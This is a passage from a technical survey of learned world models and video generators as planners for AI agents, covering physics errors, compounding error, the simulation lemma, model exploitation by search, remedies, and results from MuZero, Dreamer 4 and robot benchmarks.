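where v₀ and h₀ are its speed and height at the start and g is the acceleration due to gravity. A ball released from rest has v₀ = 0. If it starts 10 centimeters up and the barrier is 12 centimeters high, the right-hand side is negative at the top. No speed satisfies the equation, so the ball has to roll back. In the generated videos, the ball cleared 43 of 49 barriers that were higher than its starting point. The prompt had said only that the ball moved along the track under gravity.

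To get this right, a model has to carry the ball's energy forward from one moment to the next. The tested models responded mostly to what was near the ball. The ball sped up and slowed down with the bumps in the track, but on a steady downhill slope it accelerated at most about a third as much as it should have. In the fitted equations, the effect of earlier slopes on the ball's speed faded within a fraction of a second.

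The models also made errors when one event led to another. In the simulation with three paddles, the ball always hit them in the same order. The open-weight models never reproduced that order, and the three proprietary models did so in 12 to 24 percent of videos.

When the prompt said that the ball came to rest in a tray, six of the seven models tested this way put the ball there in 98 to 100 percent of videos. A neutral prompt lowered the share by 33 to 96 percentage points. Li and colleagues also used the physics simulator to continue the motion from the ball's speed and direction after its last correct bounce. For those six models, the ball reached the tray 14 to 76 percentage points less often in the simulations than in the generated videos. The models had evidently altered the ball's motion to match the outcome in the prompt.

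Even the apparent strength of gravity depended on the length of the clip requested, because models tended to fit the whole event into it. Apparent gravity varies with the inverse square of the time a fall takes, so squeezing an 8-second event into 3 seconds makes gravity look about 7 times stronger, since (8/3)² ≈ 7. Li and colleagues measured factors of 5.6 to 7.3.

These results are a problem for a planner that describes its actions in words. It has to predict whether an action would succeed, but including the intended result in the description makes the video more likely to show success. The captions in the Genie 4 demonstration could bias its video in the same way. However, Li and colleagues didn't test Genie 4, and all nine models they did test generate clips without accepting actions partway through. A model that receives only a robot's movements has no stated outcome to copy, though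 it could still simulate speed and energy incorrectly.

Other tests gave similar results. In *Apple-π* (2026), video models did better on cases involving one physical law than on cases where the result of one law, such as a position or speed, became the starting point for the next. They also did better on simulated scenes than on real ones. One example in *Principia* (2026) correctly shows a solid cylinder outpacing a hollow one. In another, a video of a falling ball, an extra ball appears from nowhere.

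Building physics into the model seems to help. *CompAdapt* (2026) scored how well videos kept to a constant acceleration while the moving object changed size. Correct simulated videos scored 0.85. CompAdapt's own method, which models the motion explicitly, scored 0.66, compared with 0.50 for Google's Veo 3 and 0.34 for Sora. For circular motion followed by a collision, the method scored within 0.02 of the correct videos. But its designers chose the types of motion in advance, so the approach is closer to writing part of the simulator by hand than to learning one from video.

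### How well models follow a robot's actions

A robot planner needs a model that responds correctly to the robot's movements. In *WorldArena*, Shang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested 14 models on videos of a two-armed robot performing 50 kinds of task. They first trained the models whose training software was available, using 2,000 of these videos, then tested all 14 on another 500.

Some of the models received a written instruction, and others received the robot's actions. The table gives scores from 0 to 1 for several of them. An AI model judged how realistic the contact between robot and objects looked and how well the video followed the instruction. The path score compares the arm's movement in the generated video with its movement in the real recording.

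| Model | Input | Realistic contact | Accurate arm path | Follows instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Veo 3.1 | text | 0.79 | 0.12 | 0.93 |
| Wan 2.6 | text | 0.73 | 0.12 | 0.85 |
| CtrlWorld | actions | 0.62 | 0.48 | 0.73 |
| Cosmos-Predict 2.5 | actions | 0.55 | 0.29 | 0.58 |
| Cosmos-Predict 2.5 | text | 0.39 | 0.08 | 0.27 |

Veo 3.1 and Wan 2.6, two commercial video generators, produced the most convincing contact but were far less accurate about where the arm went. Part of this gap comes from missing information rather than a failure of physics. A robot can follow an instruction to pick up a bottle in many ways, and a model that receives only the instruction can't predict which one the recording shows. The commercial models also probably didn't get the extra training, since their makers keep the software private. But even CtrlWorld, which received the actions and had the best path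 score of all 14 models, got less than half of the possible points.

Shang and colleagues also gave each model three different instructions for the same starting picture and measured how much the videos differed. No model scored above 0.15. Low scores are hard to interpret, because the table and background should look the same whatever the robot does. Videos can also differ in ways the instructions didn't call for. The text version of Cosmos-Predict 2.5 produced the most varied videos but was among the worst at following instructions.

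In another test, five robot policies of different quality acted inside CtrlWorld and Cosmos-Predict 2.5. Results from CtrlWorld correlated strongly with those from a conventional simulator, while results from Cosmos-Predict 2.5 correlated less strongly. A model can therefore help tell better policies from worse ones even if its individual predictions are inaccurate. But both models made the policies look more successful than they were. Shang and colleagues suspect that the training data contained too many successful attempts.

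How realistic a model's videos looked was a poor guide to how useful the model was for planning. Shang and colleagues combined their 16 measures of video quality into one score, which correlated strongly with human ratings (0.83) but only weakly with success at planning (0.36). The tests date from February 2026 and newer models may score better, but judging them by how real they look could still be misleading.

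### Compared with the rules of chess

AlphaZero's simulator supplies several things at once, and current video models match only some of them:

| The rules of chess | Interactive video models |
|---|---|
| Give the exact next position | Give a plausible next frame |
| Remain exact for a game of any length | Drift, and in Genie 4 stop after about a minute |
| Work with the complete state of the game | Work with recent frames, which leave out facts such as weight and friction |
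| Allow a restart from any position | Allow several futures from one picture |
| List every legal move | Accept keys for movement and free text for other changes |
| Take almost no computing time | Take about as long as the events they show |
| State who has won | Give no score |

The models come closest in allowing restarts. An agent in Genie 4 can fall off a cliff without harm and start again from the same picture. Yang wanted this for practicing actions too risky to try in reality.

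Speed is a large obstacle. AlphaZero ran 800 simulations per move. An agent using a real-time model to simulate 800 one-minute futures would need more than 13 hours to generate them one after another, or 800 copies of the model running at once. Models that predict features can run faster because they don't generate images.

Free text allows more actions than keys do, but unlike the rules of chess, it doesn't limit the user to actions the agent can take. A user can ask Genie 4 to stop the rain, which no robot can do. Parker-Holder and Fruchter noted that the agent itself doesn't necessarily perform the events a user can request in Genie 3. Anyone planning with such a model would have to check that the robot could perform every step.

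Parker-Holder and Fruchter tested Genie 3 with SIMA, an agent that follows written instructions in 3D worlds. They gave SIMA a goal and sent Genie 3 only SIMA's movements. The goal therefore can't influence what Genie 3 generates, but something else has to judge whether the agent succeeded. WorldArena used another AI model as the judge, and that model can also make mistakes.

The actual state of the world is the hardest thing for these models to supply. When a user opens a door in Genie 2, the model generates a plausible room. Generated rooms add useful variety to training, but an agent that uses them to plan could choose the wrong action because the real room is different. Current interactive models are therefore better suited to training agents than to predicting what an agent's next action will do.

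## How errors in a learned model mislead a planner

Unlike the rules of chess, every learned model makes mistakes, which affect a planner in two ways. Small errors build up over a rollout, so predictions get worse the further ahead the agent looks. A planner that compares many plans also tends to choose one that the model overrates.

### How errors build up

A model bases its first prediction on the real situation and each later prediction on the one before it. Errors in any prediction therefore carry into all the later ones, a problem researchers call compounding error.

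At each step, the model adds a new error and also enlarges or shrinks the error it started with. Suppose each step adds an error of at most e and multiplies the existing error by at most L. After k steps, the total is at most

e · (1 + L + L² + … + L^(k−1))

*Understanding Rollout Error in Graph World Models* (Song and Cai, 2026) derives a bound of this form for models of networks, such as a group of AI agents and the tools they use. If e is 1, the bound after 20 steps is about 9 when L is 0.9, 20 when L is 1, and 57 when L is 1.1. Even an accurate model of a chaotic system enlarges errors, because small differences grow in the system itself.

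A model that is very accurate over one step can therefore be worse over twenty steps than a model that starts out less accurate. Zhang, Du and colleagues (2026) found an example in *Beyond One-Step Accuracy* when they compared LeWorldModel (LeWM), a small model that predicts features of camera images, with their own model, SALT. They designed SALT so that the way a step changes earlier errors depends only on the action, and they trained it on five-step rollouts instead of single predictions.

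On four simulated tasks, the learned model SALT made one-step prediction errors 1.48 to 2.19 times as large as those of another model, LeWM. Yet agents planning with SALT succeeded 92.7 percent of the time, compared with 82.7 percent for LeWM. On a task that involved pushing a T-shaped block into position, SALT's error grew about sixfold over 20 steps, while LeWM's grew about thirteenfold. Training LeWM on rollouts lowered its success rate to 77.8 percent. Zhang and colleagues evaluated only one trained model per method on each task, so part of the difference between methods could be luck.

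### The simulation lemma

The simulation lemma, a standard result, limits how far a model's errors can distort the value of a policy. It measures error by total variation, the largest difference between the model's probability for an event and the true probability. If an action either works or fails, and the model gives it a 70 percent chance of working when the true chance is 69 percent, the total variation error is 0.01.

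Let ε be the largest such error for any situation and action, and let the reward at each step lie between 0 and R. The agent discounts later rewards, multiplying a reward t steps away by γ^t, where γ is slightly below 1. The highest possible value is then R/(1 − γ). The number 1/(1 − γ), known as the effective horizon, shows roughly how many steps count. If the model gets the rewards themselves right, it misjudges the value of any policy by at most

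γεR / (1 − γ)²

The formula comes from comparing two runs of the policy side by side, one in the model and one in reality. At each step, the runs diverge with probability at most ε, so the chance that they have diverged after t steps is at most tε. Once they diverge, the model can be wrong about the reward by at most R per step. The discounted error at step t is therefore at most εR · tγ^t, and summing this over all steps gives the formula.

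With γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.01, the bound is 0.99 × 0.01 × R / 0.0001 = 99R. The highest possible value is 100R, so a model that is never more than one percentage point off could make a nearly worthless policy look nearly perfect.

This is a worst case, and the formula exaggerates even that. After more than 100 steps, tε exceeds 1, which no probability can do. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, fix this by noting that the two runs are still together after t steps with a probability of at least (1 − ε)^t. Their bound is

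R/(1 − γ) − R/(1 − γ(1 − ε))

For the same numbers, this gives about 50R. Lobel and Parr also construct a case that reaches the bound. In that case, the agent actually receives R at every step forever, but its model wrongly predicts an ε chance at each step of falling into a state with no reward and no exit. Most errors do less damage because some cancel out, some don't affect the reward, and an agent can often recover from a mistake.

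| γ | Effective horizon | Highest possible value | Simulation lemma, ε = 0.01 | Lobel and Parr's bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 steps | 10R | 0.9R | 0.8R |
| 0.99 | 100 steps | 100R | 99R | 50R |
| 0.999 | 1,000 steps | 1,000R | 9,990R | 909R |

So a model with a one percent error is safe to use for about ten steps, even in the worst case, but neither bound guarantees much over a thousand steps.

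The lemma bounds the gap between a single policy's value in the model and its value in reality. Lobel and Parr point out that an agent that picks the policy with the highest predicted value can lose up to twice that bound relative to the best policy, because the prediction may be too high for the chosen policy and too low for the best one. The lemma also defines ε as the largest error anywhere, while a learned model is usually accurate only near its training data. *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives a second version of the lemma, in which the bound grows as the agent's policy departs from the policy that collected the data. A planner trying to improve on the recorded behavior will often depart from that policy.

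### Why more search can make plans worse

Model exploitation occurs when a planner chooses actions that score well only because the model is wrong about them. Picking the plan with the highest predicted score is enough to cause it, even without an opponent or a badly designed goal.

Suppose a planner compares 1,000 equally good plans, and the model's scoring errors are independent and normally distributed around zero. On average, the highest-scoring plan's score is about 3.2 standard deviations too high. The overestimate is about 1.5 standard deviations with 10 plans and 4.9 with a million. Statisticians call this effect the optimizer's curse, as do Jia, Liu and colleagues (2026) in *Search or Scoring?*.

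In this example, the agent gets less than it expected but loses nothing by its choice, since all the plans are equally good. The agent can lose a lot if the model is less reliable about bad plans than about good ones. In another invented example, the agent has a familiar plan worth 10 points, which the model scores correctly. It also considers unusual plans that are actually worth 7 points, which the model scores with errors that have a standard deviation of 1 point.

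| Unusual plans considered | Chance that one of them looks best |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% |
| 10 | 1.3% |
| 100 | 13% |
| 1,000 | 74% |
| 10,000 | over 99.99% |

The agent is more likely to give up 3 points when it considers a larger number of unusual plans. If both the predictions and the scoring were exact, every unusual plan would score 7, so considering more of them would do no harm.

Tian, Wen and Li (2026), in *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?*, observed this in planners that other researchers had released. In one task, Wall, an agent has to go through a door to reach another room. In each round, the planner samples 300 sequences of actions and keeps the 30 whose predicted result is closest to a picture of the goal. It then samples the next 300 from around those. Tian and colleagues carried out the planner's current plan after every round, on 148 problems. The predicted result kept getting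 closer to the goal over the first 30 rounds, but the plan worked 56 percent of the time after 11 rounds, 39 percent after 30, and 28 percent after 60.

Part of the planner's failures on the Wall task came from an unusual error in the training data. The recorded positions changed only half as much as the agent's position in the images. The model learned a mixture of the two and underestimated how far actions would move the agent, so the planner chose actions that were too large. After Tian and colleagues corrected the positions and trained the model further, the success rate rose from 39 to 82 percent. The error had not shown up in the model's validation loss, the usual check on new data.

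Bad data doesn't explain everything, though. Tian and colleagues tested 13 combinations of model, task and planner. In seven, the final plan failed on 14 to 68 percent of the problems that an earlier plan had solved. In the other six, it failed on at most 8 percent.

Whether more search helps depends on why the planner fails. Jia and colleagues took tasks with a known solution and checked how the model scored it. On the block-pushing task, one model-based planner failed 34 times, and in 29 of those failures the model scored the known solution above every plan the planner had tried. The planner had missed a good plan, so a larger search could help. On Metaworld, a set of simulated robot-arm tasks, the model never scored the known solution above the plans that failed.

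The scoring method worked well on Metaworld when Jia and colleagues applied it to real outcomes, with a successful attempt scoring better than a failed one 94 percent of the time. When they applied it to predicted outcomes, the figure was 54 percent, barely above the 50 percent expected by chance. Searching four times as many plans improved the real outcomes only on tasks where the planner had been missing good plans.

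*CriticJEPA* (2026) reports a similar result for a simulated walking robot in a maze, where extra optimization mostly improved the predicted score rather than the outcome. The paper recommends using a world model to compare a few finished plans. A planner that keeps adjusting a plan to raise its predicted score is more likely to exploit the model's mistakes.

One of the five marks of AlphaZero-like goal pursuit is that the agent performs better with more search. An agent that uses a learned model may improve up to some amount of search and then get worse as it searches further.

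### How far ahead a planner can safely look

A more accurate model reduces exploitation but doesn't rule it out. In *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable*, Bhamidipaty, Whitammer and colleagues (2026) call a model exploitable if it ranks a policy above one that is actually better. They prove that, in environments with finitely many states and actions, nearly every imperfect model is exploitable if the agent can choose from a continuous range of policies. The exceptions are models that rank all policies correctly and cases where every policy is equally good. Limiting the agent to nearly optimal policies doesn't prevent exploitability.

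The theorem is less alarming than it sounds, because it counts even tiny mistakes in ranking. Bhamidipaty and colleagues therefore also ask when a model can make a large one. Suppose we care only if the model prefers the worse policy by more than R, the highest reward for one step, and that policy really is worse by more than R. Their formula then reduces to a safe effective horizon of

1 + 1/√ε

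With an error of 1 percent, such a mistake is impossible up to an effective horizon of 11 steps. With an error of 0.01 percent, the limit is 101 steps. An agent therefore needs a model a hundred times as accurate to look about ten times as far ahead with the same guarantee. Beyond these limits, mistakes of this size are possible but not certain.

### Errors that matter and errors that don't

These bounds treat all errors alike, but a robot can fetch a cup even if its model gets the color of the curtains wrong. *Not All Errors Matter* (Wang, Fan and Huang, 2026) tested how much the location of a model's errors matters.

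The world is an eight-by-eight grid of cells, divided by a wall with one door. An agent has to pick up a key, open the door and reach a goal within 60 steps. Twelve numbers describe each state. Six give the positions of the agent and the key, whether the agent is carrying the key, and whether the door is open. The other six give two colors and the positions of two distracting objects, none of which has any effect.

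Wang and colleagues made 48 models by adding different amounts of noise to the true rules, some to the numbers that matter and some to the rest. They also trained seven neural networks. With the noisy models, the planner tried all 256 sequences of four moves, carried out the first move of the best sequence and planned again. With the neural networks, it planned two moves ahead.

They measured each model's total error, which is the average squared error over all twelve numbers in a ten-step rollout. They also measured its decision-relevant error, which counts only the six numbers that matter and weights each by how much a change in it would affect the agent's prospects:

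(1/10) · Σₜ Σⱼ wⱼ · (predicted − actual)²

Here t runs over the ten steps, j over the twelve numbers, and wⱼ is zero for the irrelevant ones.

Across all 55 models, total error had a rank correlation of −0.25 with planning success, where −1 would mean that success always fell as error rose. Decision-relevant error had a correlation of −0.84. Two of the noisy models show the difference:

| Model | Total error | Decision-relevant error | Success |
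|---|---|---|---|
| True rules | 0.020 | 0 | 97% |
| Noise only on irrelevant numbers | 0.151 | 0 | 97% |
| Noise mostly on relevant numbers | 0.152 | 0.23 | 37% |

Even the true rules have some total error, because the distracting objects move at random.

Small errors in the relevant numbers did no harm because the planner rounded positions to the nearest cell. Larger errors put the agent or the key in the wrong cell, and success dropped quickly. They did more damage when the planner looked further ahead. Errors in the irrelevant numbers did no damage at any planning depth.

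Which errors matter also depends on the task. In a second version of the game, one of the colors showed which of two cells was the goal and which was a deadly trap. A model with noise on that color succeeded 97 percent of the time in the first game but 82 percent in the second. A model with similar noise on the other color stayed at 97 percent.

Part of this result follows from the design. The planner never uses the irrelevant numbers, so errors in them can't affect it. A planner that works from video has no list of what to ignore, and Wang and colleagues tried to estimate the list from data but failed. The strong correlation also comes mostly from the 48 artificial models. Neither measure reliably ranked the seven neural networks, and the network with the lowest decision-relevant error succeeded only 4 percent of the time.

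A model with a low average error can also mispredict a rare event that the agent's goal depends on. Wang and colleagues trained another network on 12,000 random moves, in which the agent rarely picked up the key. The network's average errors were small, but it never learned that the agent picks up the key by reaching it. It predicted that the door would stay shut, and the agent never reached the goal.

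The toy world illustrates the general principle of value equivalence better than it predicts how large the effect would be elsewhere. Under this principle, a model can be wrong about most of the world and still support perfect decisions, as long as it gives the right value to every policy the agent might choose. MuZero's training is meant to produce such a model.

How accurate a model is depends on the task it is used for. The European weather model predicted hurricanes' paths well but their strength badly, so it was accurate enough for planning an evacuation route but not for deciding how strong a shelter should be. An agent that pursues many goals needs a model that is accurate about everything that matters to any of them, which is much harder than modeling a single game accurately, as MuZero does.

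### Models that ignore the agent's actions

A model can also predict the future well while learning almost nothing about how actions change it. *ActSWM* (Gan, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) measures an extreme case, which it calls context collapse.

Gan and colleagues trained versions of LeWM on recordings of people playing Minecraft, then had each version predict 32 steps ahead, once using the player's actual actions and once using no actions. They compared the features of each prediction with the features of what really happened, on a scale where 1 means the two lists of features point in the same direction. The most accurate version scored 0.972 with the real actions and 0.970 without any.

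A model that predicts nearly the same future for every action is useless for choosing between them. It can still score well because recent frames usually show what the player is doing, and players tend to keep doing it. Longer histories and training on rollouts made the predictions more accurate without making them depend on the actions.

Gan and colleagues propose ActSWM, a model trained with a penalty for predicting futures that are too similar with and without actions. Training also requires it to produce states from which a fixed network can infer the action taken between them. ActSWM scored 0.923 with the real actions and 0.163 without any. It was slightly less accurate than the best LeWM but much better for planning. In 20 attempts at each task, agents using ActSWM mined a block of stone 19 times, built a pillar 17 times and placed a torch 20 times. Agents using LeWM succeeded 10, 11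 and 19 times.

The success counts are better evidence than the gap between 0.923 and 0.163, because the training rewarded that gap directly. A model could also satisfy the penalty by predicting a wrong future for a player who does nothing. Researchers could check for this only by taking different actions from the same starting point and comparing the results, which recordings don't allow.

### Remedies and their costs

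Some remedies improve the model, and others change how the planner uses it. *Measuring the Planner in Latent World Model Evaluation* (2026) counts choosing an overrated plan as the planner's error, because a different planner might avoid that plan with the same model.

The simplest remedy is to keep rollouts short. The simulation lemma's bound grows with roughly the square of the horizon, and *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* gives this as the reason why some methods use rollouts of fewer than ten steps. But the agent then can't simulate anything that happens later. It has to rely on a value function to estimate the rest, as AlphaZero does when its search stops, and that estimate can also be wrong. If a sacrifice brings benefits only after fifty steps, the agent will treat it as a loss unless the value function's estimate includes those benefits.

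Another remedy is to train an ensemble of several models and penalize plans on which their predictions disagree. The predictions usually differ more where the models had little training data. On Wall, Tian and colleagues found that penalizing disagreement among five models raised the success rate from 39 to 61 percent. But training and running several models takes more computation, and models trained on the same data can share the same mistake. On Wall, for example, errors in the position records could affect all five.

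Pessimistic methods go further and assume the worst wherever the model is uncertain. One of them, MOReL, treats an action whose outcome the model can't predict reliably as if it led to a dead end. In the invented example with the familiar plan worth 10 points, subtracting 5 points from every unusual plan would protect the agent almost completely, but it would also make the agent reject an unusual plan worth 14. A program that penalized every unfamiliar move might never have played AlphaGo's 37th move against Lee Sedol.

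A related approach is to stay close to what people have done. On 168 new Metaworld tasks, Jia and colleagues had the robot carry out the average of the 30 most similar human or scripted demonstrations, without using a model. This solved 127 tasks. Using the model to choose among the demonstrations solved at most 87. But an agent that averages demonstrations is unlikely to do much better than the demonstrators. On the block-pushing task, where the model was more reliable, starting the planner's search from the demonstrations and improving on them worked better.

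Tian and colleagues propose a check that takes less computation. A small network infers which actions would have produced the predicted states, and the planner lowers a plan's score if its actions don't match. On the Wall task, this raised success from 39 to 76 percent, and it added at most 3.1 percent to planning time on the tasks they timed. But for planners that rarely exploited their model, it had no clear benefit and sometimes seemed to do harm. In one case, success fell from 67 to 52 percent.

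Predicting abstract states, such as V-JEPA 2's features, also helps, because a model can't make errors about details it leaves out. At the extreme, the model skips the intermediate states and predicts only how well a plan will turn out. *Predict the Reward, Not the World* (2026) shows the theoretical advantage. If each simulated step has an error of at most ε, the error over H steps can reach Hε, up to a maximum of 1, whereas a direct prediction has a single error that doesn't build up.

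But a direct prediction of success at one goal doesn't help an agent pursue a different goal. Abstract states can also leave out information needed for a new task, like the color that marked the trap in Wang and colleagues' second game.

The last remedy, and often a very effective one, is closed-loop control, in which the agent replans after each observation. In Tian and colleagues' tests, replanning raised success from 64 to 70 percent on a task where a robot arm moves a cube and from 39 to 88 percent on the Wall task, although the Wall planner also stopped each search after 10 rounds. However, the agent has to plan more often, and each search has to finish before the next action is due. Faster models help, and Zhang and colleagues cut planning time to about a third by using a much smaller predictor.

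Replanning doesn't correct a model that makes the same mistake every time. The agent whose network never learned about picking up the key saw the real grid again after every step, but it still wandered back and forth for all 60 steps.

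## How much lookahead in learned models has improved agents

Lookahead with a learned model can usefully improve an agent, although errors in the model limit the gain. Researchers have measured this gain in games, in simulated homes and on real robots. In this work, it is easy to check whether an agent keeps improving when it searches more and whether it beats the best humans, which are two of the marks of AlphaZero-like goal pursuit. Most of these agents perform far below the best humans, so comparing them with a good policy that acts without searching is often more informative. If the policy does equally well, the agent's skill comes from training rather than lookahead.

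### What search adds to MuZero

MuZero uses search in three ways. During training, search improves the moves it plays, which changes the experience it learns from. MuZero also trains its policy to match the search results. After training, it still searches before each action. In *On the Role of Planning in Model-Based Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Hamrick, Friesen and colleagues (2020) tested these uses separately on eight tasks, including Go on a small nine-by-nine board, the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban, two versions of Pac-Man, and simulated bodies that have to stand, run or swing upright.

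On their scale, an untrained network scores 0 and the complete MuZero scores 100. These are the median scores:

| Where the agent searches more than one step ahead | Median score |
|---|---|
| Nowhere | 46.7 |
| To set training targets | 68.5 |
| To choose moves during training | 66.7 |
| For both of these | 90.3 |
| For both, and when acting after training | 100 |

Most of the gain came from search during training, since the policy still scored about 90 with search switched off afterward. In another test, on the tasks other than Go, searching when acting added 7.4 points. Only Go and Acrobot, the swinging task, benefited strongly from searching when acting.

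The searches didn't have to look far ahead either. Hamrick and colleagues limited the training searches to a depth of two steps, with the same number of simulations, and the resulting policy still performed reasonably well when tested without search, even in Sokoban and Go. A two-step search can be enough because it ends with the value function's estimate of future rewards. As training improves those estimates, the search accounts better for what happens after the two steps. Deeper searches helped in Go, Sokoban, Acrobot and Ms. Pac-Man, but they made the agent worse at the simpler version of Pac-Man.

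More search after training did not reliably help. The agents had trained with 10 to 50 simulations per move, depending on the task. When they used 625 simulations per move after training, their scores on Acrobot and Sokoban improved slightly, but the median score across tasks fell by 4.7 points.

When Hamrick and colleagues eliminated model errors by letting the trained agents search in the game itself, the median score rose by only about 2 points. The score more than doubled in Ms. Pac-Man, but there the simulator exposed hidden information, such as when the ghosts would stop being edible. Breadth-first search, which tries every move instead of focusing on moves the policy favors, ruined performance even in the exact game, probably because the value function was unreliable for moves the agent rarely makes. Even with a perfect simulator, effective search therefore needs good estimates of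 the positions it reaches.

Planning also helped agents little in unfamiliar situations. Hamrick and colleagues trained agents on 5, 10 or 100 Pac-Man mazes and tested them on new ones. Searching in the learned model helped very slightly up to 125 simulations, but scores dropped sharply with more. Searching in the exact game helped more, but scores leveled off far below what an agent could reach by training on the new mazes.

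These tests may understate the value of search, because many of the tasks require little reasoning. Search mattered far more to AlphaGo Zero in full-size Go, although that program also had exact rules and a value function trained on millions of games.

### Why MuZero's model limits further search

Jinke He and colleagues found a reason why searching longer in a learned model helps so little. They trained MuZero agents to balance a pole on a cart, land a spacecraft and play Breakout. For each of many situations, they compared the predicted and true values of every possible sequence of four or eight actions. The errors tended to be larger for sequences the agent was less likely to choose.

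This is a problem because a better policy has to differ from the current one. On the pole and spacecraft tasks, models from early in training badly misjudged the better policies that the same agents adopted later. A longer search in a model won't find a better course of action if the model doesn't predict that it is better.

The policy partly protects the agent from these errors by steering the search toward actions the model knows well. He et al. removed this guidance so that the search treated all actions alike. They also replaced the value function with simulated play to isolate the model's contribution. The unguided search with the learned model worked to some degree on the pole task and failed completely on the other two. The guided search improved on the policy in the pole and spacecraft tasks, though by much less than a search with the exact rules. In Breakout, it never beat the policy.

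The policy that makes MuZero's search reliable also keeps the search close to what the agent already does. An agent can escape this limit by acting in the real environment and training its model on the results, as MuZero does over millions of games. Outside games, a world model is supposed to spare the agent those extra attempts.

### Dreamer 4 practices in a model

If search matters mostly during training, an agent might use its world model only for training. Dreamer 4, a Google DeepMind agent from September 2025, does this in the video game Minecraft. In *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025) had it try to find a diamond, which takes experienced players about 20 minutes and 24,000 mouse and keyboard actions. Dreamer 4 had to learn this from recordings, without practicing in the game.

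Its training has three phases:

1. *World-model pretraining.* The model learns to predict the next video frame from earlier frames and the player's actions, using 2,541 hours of recorded play. It needs surprisingly few recorded actions. With actions for only 100 of those hours, it gained at least 85 percent of the accuracy that the full set of actions would have added.
2. *Policy and reward model.* Hafner and colleagues extend the network so that it also imitates the players' actions on a given task and predicts the reward. There are 20 tasks, such as mining a log or crafting an iron pickaxe, and each gives a reward when the agent completes it.
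3. *Reinforcement learning in imagination.* The policy starts from a recorded situation and plays on inside the world model, while the reward model scores the results. Actions that lead to better results than the value function predicted become more likely, and the others become less likely. A penalty keeps the policy close to the one that imitates players.

After this, Dreamer 4 acts on its policy alone, without search, so giving it more computing time per action can't improve its play.

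Hafner and colleagues tested each agent in 1,000 games of up to an hour, starting with no items in a random world. The table shows the percentage of games in which an agent obtained each item. VPT is an earlier OpenAI agent that imitates players. The next three columns show agents that also learned by imitation. The first was trained from scratch, the second started from Google's vision-language model Gemma 3, and the third started from Dreamer 4's world model.

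| Item | VPT | From scratch | From Gemma 3 | From the world model | Dreamer 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log | 84.3 | 97.3 | 98.5 | 99.6 | 99.1 |
| Planks | 65.3 | 95.7 | 98.3 | 99.6 | 98.9 |
| Crafting table | 4.7 | 93.5 | 97.2 | 99.1 | 98.5 |
| Stick | 52.6 | 95.0 | 97.7 | 98.9 | 98.7 |
| Wooden pickaxe | 0.0 | 86.5 | 94.1 | 97.3 | 96.6 |
| Cobblestone | 6.9 | 83.9 | 91.6 | 97.2 | 95.9 |
| Stone pickaxe | 0.0 | 53.8 | 76.7 | 89.4 | 90.1 |
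| Iron ore | 0.1 | 26.5 | 46.3 | 62.9 | 66.7 |
| Furnace | 0.0 | 16.2 | 42.4 | 51.1 | 58.1 |
| Iron ingot | 0.1 | 4.3 | 22.5 | 27.8 | 39.5 |
| Iron pickaxe | 0.0 | 0.6 | 11.2 | 16.9 | 29.0 |
| Diamond | none | none | none | none | 0.7 |

The last two columns show the effect of practice in the model. Practice made no difference to the easy items, but it raised the success rate for the iron pickaxe from 16.9 to 29.0 percent, and the agent reached it in about 13 minutes instead of 17. Even before practice, imitation starting from the world model did far better than imitation from scratch, so learning to predict video also helped.

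Dreamer 4 found a diamond in 0.7 percent of games. The successful games took 20.7 minutes on average, close to the human average, but experienced players succeed more often. Earlier agents had also found diamonds, but they had practiced in the real game. A version of VPT needed 194,000 hours of practice, and Dreamer 3, which had simpler crafting controls, needed 1,400.

Dreamer 4 is good evidence for Yang's proposal that agents can practice in a learned model, but people supplied its long-term plan. During the tests, it received a fixed list of 25 steps, from mining logs to mining the diamond. The imitation agents compared with it in the last four columns received the same list. Dreamer 4's training discounts later rewards by a factor of 0.997 per step, giving an effective horizon of about 333 steps, or 17 seconds of play, and its world model remembers only the last 9.6 seconds.

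### Lookahead in simulated homes

*World-in-World* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether video models help agents choose actions. At each decision, a policy proposes several sequences of actions. Software translates each sequence into input the video model accepts, such as text, a camera path or robot movements, and the model generates a video of the predicted result. A scoring step then picks the most promising sequence. The agent carries out part of it, looks around and plans again.

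They used this loop in four simulated environments. The table shows results with a vision-language model proposing the actions, and the last column gives the best result in the main comparison of video models.

| Task | Episodes | Without a world model | With the best world model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognize an object that is partly hidden or seen from an odd angle | 551 | 50.3% | 64.8% |
| Find the spot where a photograph was taken | 144 | 35.4% | 46.5% |
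| Explore a building and answer a question about it | 184 | 45.7 points | 48.6 points |
| Handle objects with a robot arm | 200 | 44.5% | 46.5% |

The photograph task gives the clearest evidence that lookahead helps, because the agent uses the generated videos only to decide where to go. In the recognition and question tasks, it can also use them as extra views when it answers, so part of the gain may not come from choosing better actions.

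On the robot tasks, lookahead added only four successes in 200 attempts. Zhang and colleagues suggest that contact between objects is harder to predict than a change of view. Lookahead helped a weaker policy far more, raising its success rate from 24.0 to 44.7 percent, but that only brought it level with the stronger policy acting without a world model.

How well a model responded to the agent's actions mattered more than how good its videos looked. Zhang and colleagues call this responsiveness controllability and measure it by comparing the predicted view with the view the agent would have had. They improved it by training video models on recordings that paired actions with their results. This training raised the 14-billion-parameter Wan 2.1's success on the photograph task from 38.2 to 45.1 percent. After the training, Stable Video Diffusion (SVD), which has 1.5 billion parameters, scored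 61.0 percent on recognition, more than a much larger version of Wan 2.2 scored without that training.

Increasing the number of recordings from 400 to 80,000 also raised SVD's recognition score from 56.8 to 61.0 percent and Wan 2.1's from 60.3 to 63.3 percent. These gains are modest for 200 times as much data, though the larger model seemed to have more room to improve.

Running SVD about 11 times per episode instead of 3 also raised the agent's recognition score from 53.4 to 61.0 percent. AlphaZero likewise improves with more search, but this result covers only a tiny range of computation. It also comes from the task in which extra videos can help with the answer itself. Over longer horizons, the models tracked the scene poorly, and giving them a panoramic view didn't consistently help.

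### Planning on physical robots

*V-JEPA 2* (2025) reports tests of a robot arm that planned with the model of that name, which predicts features instead of pictures. The tests took place in two laboratories that didn't appear in the training recordings. For each movement, the planner ran ten rounds of search with 800 candidates each, scoring them against a photograph of the goal. The arm then moved at most about 13 centimeters before the planner searched again.

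Each task had ten trials per laboratory. Octo, the comparison, is a policy that imitates demonstrations and doesn't search.

| Task | V-JEPA 2 | Octo |
|---|---|---|
| Reach a position | 100% | 100% |
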